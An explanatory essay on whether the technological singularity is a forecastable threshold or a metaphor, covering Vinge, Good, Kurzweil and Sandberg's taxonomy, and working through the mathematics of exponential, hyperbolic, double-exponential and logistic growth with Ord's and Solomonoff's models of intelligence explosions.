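# Is the singularity a forecastable threshold or a metaphor for accelerating change?

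## What Vinge, Kurzweil and others meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history caused by technology. In the most familiar account, technology has taken over from biology as the carrier of human evolution, its pace of change keeps increasing, and it will reach a point beyond which nobody alive today can predict the future. Proponents have mostly placed that point in the first half of the twenty-first century, but they disagree about what happens then. Some use the term to mean the accelerating pace of technological change, others the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, and others a limit on forecasting. By 2026, several heads of AI companies were saying that the singularity had already begun, but nobody can check that claim without knowing which meaning they intend.

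The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or grows without limit. The function 1/x has one at zero. It equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and it has no value at zero. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where density becomes infinite in the standard equations. Around that centre is the event horizon, a surface from which no light escapes, so an outside observer can't see what happens inside. Writers on technology have drawn on both ideas, growth without limit and a horizon that hides what lies beyond it. Neither implies the other, because the values of 1/x are predictable right up to zero, and a forecaster may be unable to predict anything past next year even though nothing is becoming infinite.

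### Von Neumann and Good

The phrase that later writers quote most comes from Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of the theory of computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these made it look as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue in its familiar form.

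Ulam was paraphrasing von Neumann, and he does not date the conversation or make clear who chose the word "singularity". His sentence does not mention a particular curve, a year or a thinking machine. Just before it, he quotes von Neumann's remark that "the present curiosities in science may cease" and quite different things may occupy people's minds, so the conversation may have been as much about the future of science as about its speed.

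The word was probably chosen carefully, though. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, as e^(1/z) does near zero. On the next page, Ulam writes that von Neumann's very detailed knowledge of history shaped his political forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is already known, but it cannot reach a singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, but they suggest a point where extrapolation fails more than one where some quantity becomes infinite.

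The British statistician I. J. Good brought intelligent machines into the discussion. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

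The argument depends on only one of the many activities in the definition, designing machines. A machine that did this better than every engineer would start the loop even if it wrote poor verse. The argument also assumes that the difficulty of finding each improvement doesn't rise faster than the ability of the designers. If it does, better machines will still design better machines, but the improvements will get smaller and there will be no explosion. Good's account also includes some unpredictability. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, Good wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

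### Vinge

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its present name. The earliest citation under *Singularity* in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* is a short piece he wrote for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", though he had used the term on a panel the year before. In the *Omni* piece, Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then have reached "a kind of singularity", a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He complains that anyone who wants to set a story more than a century ahead has to put a nuclear war in between to keep the story's world intelligible.

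A decade later, Vinge (1993) turned this into an argument in *Technological Singularity*, a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He argued that the change would be caused by the creation of "entities with greater-than-human intelligence" and listed four ways this might happen. Computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together with their users; the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and because hardware was improving steadily, Vinge concluded that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

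Vinge used an analogy to explain why greater intelligence would change the pace of history. Natural selection solves problems by trying solutions out in the world, one generation at a time. Humans can simulate the possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would be to humans what humans are to other animals. They would also create even more intelligent machines, in even less time. This is Good's feedback loop, and Vinge credits Good with "the essence of the runaway", but objects that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

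Vinge thought the singularity required a superhuman mind, whereas von Neumann's version, as Vinge read it, could result from enough ordinary inventions. Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence and comments that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhumanity the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He repeated the point in a 2001 interview that the dictionary entry *Singularity* also cites. There he said that von Neumann's notion resembled his own in that technological progress would make the situation unknowable, but that the fundamental reason for a technological singularity is that technology creates something smarter than a human.

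Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a mind of human type that runs very fast. Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind, which he could only illustrate with the example of a dog's mind that, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would probably not arrive at any human insight. The distinction affects how much anyone can say about the aftermath. People can at least guess at what a fast human mind would do, because it would do what they would have done eventually, only much sooner. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from considering the strong kind.

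Unlike many later accounts, Vinge's essay describes what the world would look like without a singularity. At a 1992 workshop, a minority of participants estimated that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, so those computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If the second group were right, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. The result would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress.

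Vinge named the singularity for its consequence, although he defined it by its cause. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, of which Elon University keeps a record, he explained that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, his slides for a conference that year, he again described the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect beyond that of present-day humans, and presented the name as an analogy.

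### Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularize the word, started from the pace of change and saw superhuman intelligence as one of its results. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) proposed a law covering every evolutionary process, including technology. Each stage produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. People also put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expected another to take over each time and continue the overall trend.

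Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If that doubling time stayed fixed, the twenty-first century would contain about 14,800 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil arrives at about 20,000 because he assumes that the doubling time also shrinks. Sums of this kind are very large, but they don't give a date for the singularity. With a fixed doubling time, each decade contains twice as much change as the one before it and differs from it in no other way.

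*The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), places the singularity in a six-stage history of the universe. Each stage brings a new way to store and process information, first in atoms, then in DNA, then in brains, then in the hardware and software that humans make. In the fifth epoch human intelligence merges with its technology, and in the sixth the merged intelligence spreads through the universe. Each epoch uses the methods of the previous one to create the next, so technology continues biological evolution, but at a faster pace. Kurzweil estimates that the most advanced mammals added about one cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years, while the capacity of computers was doubling roughly every year. He supports the continuity with charts of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, but their value as evidence depends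 on how one chooses the milestones.

In this scheme the singularity is a period rather than an instant. Kurzweil's 2005 chapter defines it as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". He writes that growth rates will look essentially vertical by the middle of the century, but "from a strictly mathematical perspective, the growth rates will still be finite". In his account, history will appear to rupture for people who have not enhanced their own minds, while those who have merged with the technology will keep up with it. The earlier essay contains the same reservation almost word for word, beside its much-quoted description of the singularity as "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

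Kurzweil said in a 2003 exchange with the roboticist Hans Moravec, over the equations behind such growth, that he used the word "as a metaphor". He says so again in *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024), adding that "exponential growth does not imply infinity". But the metaphor has shifted from referring mainly to the steepness of growth in his earlier texts to referring mainly to our inability to comprehend the change in the latest one. In 2001 Kurzweil rejected the view that nobody can see past the event horizon. He had found it difficult to look beyond the emergence of superhuman machines when he wrote his first book in the 1980s, but after about twenty years of thought he believed that people could make meaningful statements about life afterwards. In 2024 he justifies the metaphor by "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our current level of intelligence", and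 grants that nobody can say with confidence what life will then be like.

If Kurzweil means a period, that helps explain why his dates seem to shift. In the 2005 chapter, he says the singularity begins with the fifth epoch. In the 2024 book, he says humanity is still in the fourth, and that the fifth will begin when a machine passes the Turing test by conversing in text so that nobody can tell it from a person. He expected that in 2029, yet he dates the singularity itself to around 2045. A period may well begin sixteen years before the date people attach to it, but then someone who asks in 2035 whether the threshold has passed could get either answer from Kurzweil.

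Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts reconstructs from his book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 computations per second. He projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10^17 computations per second and the world will spend $10^12 a year on computing, so each year's new hardware will match the capacity of the whole human race. He doesn't call this the singularity, because it does not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He applies the term to the mid-2040s, when he projects that $1,000 will buy 10^26 computations per second and each year's new hardware will exceed all of human intelligence a billion times over. AI Impacts objects that, if the singularity is a particular event, nothing in the argument explains why it should happen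 at a billion times human capacity rather than at parity. The figure might serve as an upper bound on the level of hardware at which something disruptive ought to have happened. The objection is a good one, because Kurzweil calculates when hardware will reach a given level but chooses the level himself.

Kurzweil also influenced how people read von Neumann. In both the 2001 essay and the 2005 chapter, he presents Ulam's paraphrase as von Neumann's own words, and in the chapter he reads it as an observation that human progress is exponential. Ulam wrote "ever accelerating", which describes many curves besides the exponential.

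### Nine meanings and three senses

By the time the philosopher Anders Sandberg surveyed the literature, "singularity" had so many meanings that some critics wanted to drop the word. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg lists nine and notes that writers often combine several, as Vinge does in his 1993 essay. He also names three major groupings, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The right-hand column below assigns each of the nine meanings to the grouping it fits best.

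| Sandberg's meaning | Content | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Accelerating change |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Accelerating change |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Intelligence explosion |
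| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | Intelligence explosion |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | Prediction horizon |
| F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | None by itself |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis changes the dynamics | Accelerating change |
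| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and starts to slow | Accelerating change |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date | Accelerating change |

Some entries fit only loosely. A phase transition, such as posthumans succeeding humans, is an outcome that either rapid change or superhuman machines might produce. Infinite progress is the only entry that uses "singularity" in its literal mathematical sense, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, think it plausible. Many critics have nonetheless assumed that every version involves infinite progress and have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical.

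The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had arrived at much the same division in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog that gives each school a core claim and a strong claim. For accelerating change, the core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, from which one can predict with fair precision when machines will cross key thresholds. For the event horizon school, the core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind, and the strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. For the intelligence explosion, the core claim is Good's loop, and the strong claim is that the loop runs away and quickly produces minds far beyond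 the human level.

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who describes the year 2099 by extending the trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI is predicting what the event-horizon school says nobody can predict, and is assuming a pace that the explosion school says will no longer hold. This contradiction is a bigger problem for Kurzweil than for Vinge, who used a hardware trend only to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive. That is consistent with holding that its consequences are unknowable. Yudkowsky and Sandberg both classify Vinge's view under unpredictability, which Yudkowsky calls the original meaning of the term. Unpredictability is the original reason for the name, but Vinge defined the event itself as the creation of a superhuman mind.

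### What would count as a threshold

Accelerating change does not by itself imply a threshold. A quantity that doubles every ten years can do so for centuries without passing any point that differs from the rest, so continued growth alone would not show that a threshold had been crossed. One possible threshold is a break in the pattern, when growth leaves its earlier curve because it slows or a crisis intervenes. Another is a stated speed, such as world output doubling within a single year, or Kurzweil's criterion that progress becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. An observer could identify either if someone had first specified the data series and the criterion. A break is harder to date because the first years of a slowdown look much like ordinary noise.

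The intelligence explosion has two possible thresholds, which need not coincide. The first is the creation of a sufficiently intelligent machine. Good's definition is very demanding, because a machine would fail it if any person could still keep up in even one intellectual activity. Vinge's greater-than-human intelligence is vaguer and perhaps easier to reach. Broad comparison with the best human performers could show that a machine had met either standard. The second threshold is the start of a self-sustaining feedback loop, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction. The loop sustains itself when each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. To show that this had happened, researchers would have to observe several rounds of machines designing their successors and find that the gains held up or that the rounds kept getting shorter. They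 would also have to separate the machines' contribution from that of extra money, chips and human researchers, which can speed up progress without any such loop. A machine could meet Good's definition even if each successor proved harder to design than the last, so the first threshold could be passed without the second ever being reached.

The prediction horizon is a limit on what forecasters can foresee, so it has to be tested on forecasts. Suppose people record predictions for many future dates and score them as the dates arrive. The threshold has been passed if methods that used to beat simple guesses stop doing so for everything after a certain date, and if better forecasters could not have done better with what was known at the time. This can only be judged afterwards, but a shrinking forecast range would be a sign in advance. Vinge described science-fiction writers who had once been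 able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead and now met "an opaque wall across the future" much nearer the present. If the wall stands at a fixed date, the useful range of forecasts should shrink from decades to years and then to months as that date approaches. If it stays the same distance ahead as time passes, it is the ordinary limit of foresight that people in every century have had.

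## Which growth curves contain a threshold

Whether accelerating change leads to a threshold depends on the curve it follows. Writers on the singularity mostly use five curves. A linear quantity grows by the same amount every year. An exponential quantity grows by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time stays fixed. In double exponential growth, the annual growth rate rises exponentially. In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity, so the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Logistic growth begins like exponential growth and slows as it approaches a ceiling.

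Every curve in the table below starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 10% a year. A is the quantity, t is the time in years, and dA/dt is the rate at which A is rising. exp(x) means e^x, where e is about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses exp.

| Curve | Value at time t | dA/dt | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + 0.1t | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 | 4 |
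| Exponential | e^(0.1t) | 0.1A | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 20 |
| Double exponential | exp(e^(0.1t) − 1) | 0.1A(1 + ln A) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 595 | 194 million |
| Hyperbolic | 10/(10 − t) | 0.1A^2 | 2 | 10 | none | none |
| Logistic, ceiling 10 | 10/(1 + 9e^(−0.111t)) | 0.111A(1 − A/10) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 7.6 |

After five years, all five values are still between 1.5 and 2. The hyperbola becomes infinite at year 10, and its formula gives no meaningful value after that.

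A curve has a threshold if some date on it stands out whatever units or axes people choose. The hyperbola C/(T − t) has one at T, where it goes to infinity. The logistic curve has one at its midpoint, where its growth starts to slow. An exponential has no such date. Starting the clock s years later just multiplies the curve by a constant, because e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) × e^(kt), so every stretch of it is a scaled copy of any other stretch of the same length. The growth rate of a double exponential is an exponential, so it has no date at which acceleration sets in either.

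### The knee of the curve

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) nonetheless gives exponential growth a turning point. He calls it the "knee of the curve", when the trend becomes noticeable, and writes that growth turns explosive shortly afterwards. He marks the knee on a chart with linear axes, where the nearly flat line turns upward.

The point where an exponential curve seems to bend depends on where the chart ends. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. After ten years it reaches 1,024. On a chart just tall enough to show this, the line passes a tenth of the height at about year 6.7, which is roughly where a reader would see the bend. After twenty years the quantity reaches 1,048,576. On a chart of that height, the line passes a tenth of the height at about year 16.7, and at year 6.7 it is only a ten-thousandth of the way up, too low to distinguish from the axis.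 The apparent bend is always about 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the line is straight.

The physicist Theodore Modis points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the supposed knee of an exponential curve moves into the future as one increases the vertical scale. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had already made a broader argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He argued that if the singularity is the nearly vertical part of an exponential, people at any time in the past could have drawn a chart with the singularity at its right-hand edge. Kelly reproduces a set of graphs by Philip Winston that extend the same curve by ten years at a time. With each extension, the part that had looked vertical now looks flat, and a new vertical part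 appears at the end.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) accepted the mathematics, writing that "an exponential looks the same everywhere", but wrote that growth is still explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists took any interest. About ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, again in three doublings, with far greater consequences.

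This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the threshold a level, and that level has to come from knowledge about the world. A network becomes important when it reaches a large share of the people who might use it, and the curve doesn't show how many people that is. The threshold also comes from outside the curve in two stories that Kurzweil tells about exponential growth. In one, lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1% of a lake, and seven doublings later they cover all of it, so the threshold is the size of the lake. In the other, from his 2001 essay, an emperor agrees to pay for the invention of chess with one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Kurzweil writes that the trouble comes in the second half of the board, and that computing, with slightly more than 32 doublings behind it, had just got there. But every square holds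 one grain more than all the earlier squares together, so the halfway point matters only because a chessboard has 64 squares and the emperor has a limited amount of rice, and no one knows how many doublings computing will have in total.

### When growth reaches infinity

A more general growth rule shows which curves have a date built into them. Let dA/dt = kA^r, where k sets the pace and r measures how strongly the size of A feeds back into its growth. Doubling A multiplies its rate of growth by 2^r. Moving all the A terms to one side and integrating from a starting value A0 gives, for any r other than 1,

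A^(1−r) = A0^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt.

If r is below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily and A grows as a power of time. Growth is linear when r = 0, quadratic when r = 1/2, and follows the tenth power of time when r = 0.9. Every growing exponential eventually overtakes even the tenth power. If r is exactly 1, the integral gives ln A = ln A0 + kt, so A grows exponentially as A = A0e^(kt).

If r is above 1, the factor (1 − r) is negative, so the right-hand side falls and reaches zero at a finite date. The left-hand side is then 1 divided by a positive power of A, and it can reach zero only if A becomes infinite. For r = 2 the equation becomes 1/A = 1/A0 − kt, or

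A = A0/(1 − kA0t),

which blows up at T = 1/(kA0). Since kA0 is the growth rate at the start, a quantity that begins by growing at 10% a year becomes infinite after ten years. Its first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, the next one and a quarter, and the whole infinite series adds up to ten. For other values of r above 1, the blow-up date is 1/(r − 1) divided by the initial growth rate. With the same 10% start, r = 1.1 gives a blow-up after 100 years and r = 1.01 after 1,000 years. Any excess over 1 is enough, but a small excess puts the date a long way off.

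After his exchange with Kurzweil, Hans Moravec worked through these cases in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He writes the exponent as (n + 1)/n and starts the quantity at 1, with k = 1. The solution is (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 corresponds to n = 1. As n increases, the exponent approaches 1, the blow-up date moves later, and the curve approaches e^t.

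Growth need not follow a power of A, however. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the condition for any rule dA/dt = f(A): Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins from the time that each small gain takes. Climbing from A to A + dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from A0 to infinity takes

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity.

If a quantity A grows at a rate f(A) that stays positive, the time it takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value to infinity. A becomes infinite at a finite date if this integral converges, and otherwise never does. For f(A) = A^2, starting from 1, the integral equals 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. For f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the integral is a logarithm that rises without limit, so A is finite at every date.

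The important borderline case is f(A) = A ln A. The integral of 1/f is ln(ln A), which rises very slowly but without limit, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. The solution, A0^(e^t), is a double exponential, which grows faster than any exponential. Starting from A = e, it reaches 10^100 after 5.4 units of time and 10^1,000,000 after 14.6. Moravec found that a similar rule, x(1 + ln x), gives exp(e^t − 1), which is also finite at every date, but that the slightly stronger x(1 + ln x)^2 gives exp(t/(1 − t)), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

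Kurzweil (2005) preferred the growth rule that does not reach infinity in finite time. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book, he assumes that computing power is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions give an ordinary exponential. He then adds that the resources people devote to computing also grow exponentially, which makes the growth double exponential. He gets the same kind of curve from dW/dt = W + W ln W, in which the logarithm represents a network effect. When a network doubles in size, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size.

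Sandberg questions the first route because it makes resources grow on a fixed schedule, when better technology would presumably enlarge the economy that pays for them. He argues that any such feedback would restore the blow-up. He is right if resources grow as any positive power of knowledge, because the total exponent then exceeds 1. If they grow only as the logarithm of knowledge, the growth rule is again W ln W and there is no blow-up. Whether Kurzweil's model contains a mathematical singularity therefore depends on how resources grow with knowledge, which nobody has measured.

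Kurzweil chose a double exponential for two reasons. First, it matched the trends to date, since the doubling time of computing power had fallen from three years to one during the twentieth century. But doubling times also fall in hyperbolic growth. Second, he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge arising from finite matter and energy. This also counts against ordinary exponentials, which pass every finite limit, only later. Sandberg notes that even a civilization spreading through space at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually outruns. Physical limits are a reason to expect every one of these curves to end, but they don't show which one growth will follow until then.

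### Feedback loops that take time

The equations so far assume that each improvement immediately starts to speed up the next. But in an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, a machine has to finish designing its successor before the successor can begin work. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

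Let A_n be the capability of the system after n rounds, and let each round add an amount f(A_n). With f(A) = A^2 and a start at 1, the successive values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is roughly double exponential, but every value is finite. If each round takes one unit of time, the system is only at 2 when the corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A^2, reaches infinity. Capability stays finite at every date even if f grows faster, because only finitely many rounds of fixed length fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even one second.

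For a singularity, the rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, a thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and a million take 14.4. The total keeps rising without limit, so again only finitely many rounds fit before any date. If the nth round takes 1/2^n years instead, infinitely many rounds fit into one year. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

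Under his theorem, the curve has a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A_n grows without bound. The gain per round need not increase. A_n grows without bound if it rises by 1 each round, or by 1/n in the nth round, because those fractions also add up to an unlimited total.

Ord uses two examples to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity. If the unit is a year and A starts at 1, the first process passes 10^600 in just over two years. The second becomes infinite after about 100 years, but gains only about 14 in its first 13 years. The date of a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast A grows before then, and a process without a singularity could still overwhelm human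 institutions.

The best-known example of shrinking rounds goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's version, AI systems take over the research that doubles computer speed. Each doubling also makes them run twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 and the third takes 0.5, and the series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... adds up to 4. At the end of each doubling, the speed equals 4/(4 − t), with t in years, so growth follows a hyperbola that goes to infinity at year 4.

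Solomonoff's original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is a little different. It starts when machines match human researchers in several fields and people begin buying more of them. The community of computer scientists, human and artificial, has size c, which is 1 at the start. It grows at a rate R times x, where R is the rate of spending and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. The growth rate of x is proportional to c, with the constant set so that x doubles every four years if c stays at 1. Combining the two equations gives a growth rate for c that contains a c^2 term, so c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R.

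Solomonoff's model reaches infinity after 4.62 years if one year's spending at the initial price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and at a hundredth it takes 21.51. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the money. Solomonoff remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and expected a hundredfold expansion in the 11-year case.

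Both versions depend on improvements arriving ever faster, but factories and experiments take time. In Ord's examples, a feedback loop takes decades if it requires a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology, months if it requires a better way to train a model, and seconds if it changes only the software around a model. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the slower parts stay as they are.

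Suppose no doubling in the 2, 1, 0.5 series can take less than a month. The first five doublings still follow the series and end shortly before year 4. After that the speed doubles every month, which is steep but ordinary exponential growth, so the speed is still finite at year 4. By year 5 the computers have completed 18 doublings and are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

Ord considers this kind of path quite plausible. Progress would begin exponentially, at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, rounds would shorten and growth would become faster than exponential. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much steeper exponential, then eventually level off near a ceiling. The threshold in this account is a period of transition between two growth rates rather than a single date.

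### Why early data cannot separate the curves

A forecaster who knew which curve technology was following could calculate whether a blow-up or a midpoint lay ahead, but the curves are nearly identical until shortly before they diverge. The table below compares a logistic curve that levels off at 1,000, an exponential that never levels off, and Moravec's (n/(n − t))^n with n = 100, which becomes infinite at t = 100. All three start at 1 with practically the same growth rate.

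| t | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Exponential, e^t | Moravec's curve, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 20.1 | 21.0 |
| 5 | 129 | 148 | 169 |
| 10 | 957 | 22,000 | 37,600 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 485 million | 4.9 billion |

At t = 5, when the exponential has grown some 150-fold, Moravec's curve is about 14% above it and the logistic curve is about 13% below it. Someone fitting an exponential to real data would also adjust its starting value and growth rate, which hides most of these gaps. Up to t = 5, a well-chosen exponential stays within about 2% of Moravec's curve and about 3% of the logistic one. If the blow-up in Moravec's curve is moved from t = 100 to t = 50, the gap between that curve and a well-chosen exponential widens only to about 3%. Measurements of technological progress are seldom accurate to a few percent, so measurements up to t = 5 would be consistent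 with a blow-up at 50, a blow-up at 100, no blow-up, or a levelling-off that is about to begin.

A curve can follow an exponential closely until shortly before it becomes infinite. Sandberg describes an earlier model of Moravec's in which human researchers alone would make computer performance grow exponentially, but computers also contribute to the research. Performance is then 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which becomes infinite at t = 0. If human researchers alone would double performance every 18 months, performance is less than 1% above the exponential trend 11 years before that point, about 65% above it two years before, and ten times the trend less than three months before.

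An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so an upward bend would be some evidence of faster-than-exponential growth. But a bend does not imply that the quantity will become infinite at a finite date. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* points out that the curve also bends upward during a shift from one exponential to a steeper one. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If that pattern continued, the quantity would grow as e^(0.05t^2), which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date.

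This is because the blow-up condition covers the whole range of A up to infinity, including the part nobody has observed. Feedback that is weak now could become strong later, or the reverse. Ord still counts it as limited evidence for an explosion if doubling capability more than doubles the rate of progress. He also recommends looking at how quickly and how far developers can reduce generation times, and suggests that regulators might require AI companies to report those times.

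The economist Ihor Kendiukhov reaches a similar conclusion in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), using a model whose growth rule changes partway. AI improves exponentially while humans do the engineering, then follows dA/dt = kA^2 once it matches them. In an illustration where AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months, the exponential phase lasts about ten years and the blow-up follows 2.16 years later. If the rule after the switch were A ln A instead, there would be no blow-up, but the data from the first ten years would be identical. Kendiukhov suggests that AI may begin to speed up its own development before it reaches the human level, in which case some sign of the later rule would appear early.

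Forecasters face the same uncertainty about ceilings. The logistic curve has the equation M/(1 + e^(−a(t−t0))), where M is the ceiling, t0 the date of the midpoint, and a the steepness. Long before the midpoint, it almost equals the exponential Me^(a(t−t0)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves that exponential unchanged, so early data fit a ceiling of a thousand and a ceiling of a million equally well. Modis calculated that the exponential is 1% above the logistic curve when the logistic has reached 1% of its ceiling, 15% above it at 13% of the ceiling, and 100% above it at the midpoint. He considers a 15% gap the point at which people can no longer confuse the two, but by then the ceiling is only about seven times the current level.

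Modis goes further and argues that Kurzweil's exponentials can't grow by much more than another factor of ten. He reasons that if the knee is the moment when a growth process begins to affect society seriously, it cannot come before the process has reached roughly a tenth of its ceiling, just as a seedling below a tenth of its final height is still vulnerable to rabbits. His examples include American oil. Cumulative production followed an exponential until about 1951, and in the early 1930s, when cars had largely replaced horses, it was at 7% of the ceiling he fitted, so it could still grow by a factor of 14.

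The examples show that some processes behave this way, but the mathematics does not require it. A technology's effect on people depends on what they use it for, and there is no general reason for that effect to begin at a fixed fraction of an unknown maximum. Anyone who applied the rule to a technology with a ceiling a million times higher would wrongly conclude that it was near its limit.

### What a blow-up date can mean

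The computer scientist Ed Felten argues against a literal reading of "singularity" in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A literal singularity would require the doubling time of machine intelligence to shrink to zero, and Felten knows of no theoretical basis for expecting that. He adds that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially, and that even faster-than-exponential growth need not become infinite. In his next post, he notes that ordinary exponential growth does not imply an explosion either. For example, a savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but its owner never suddenly becomes unimaginably rich.

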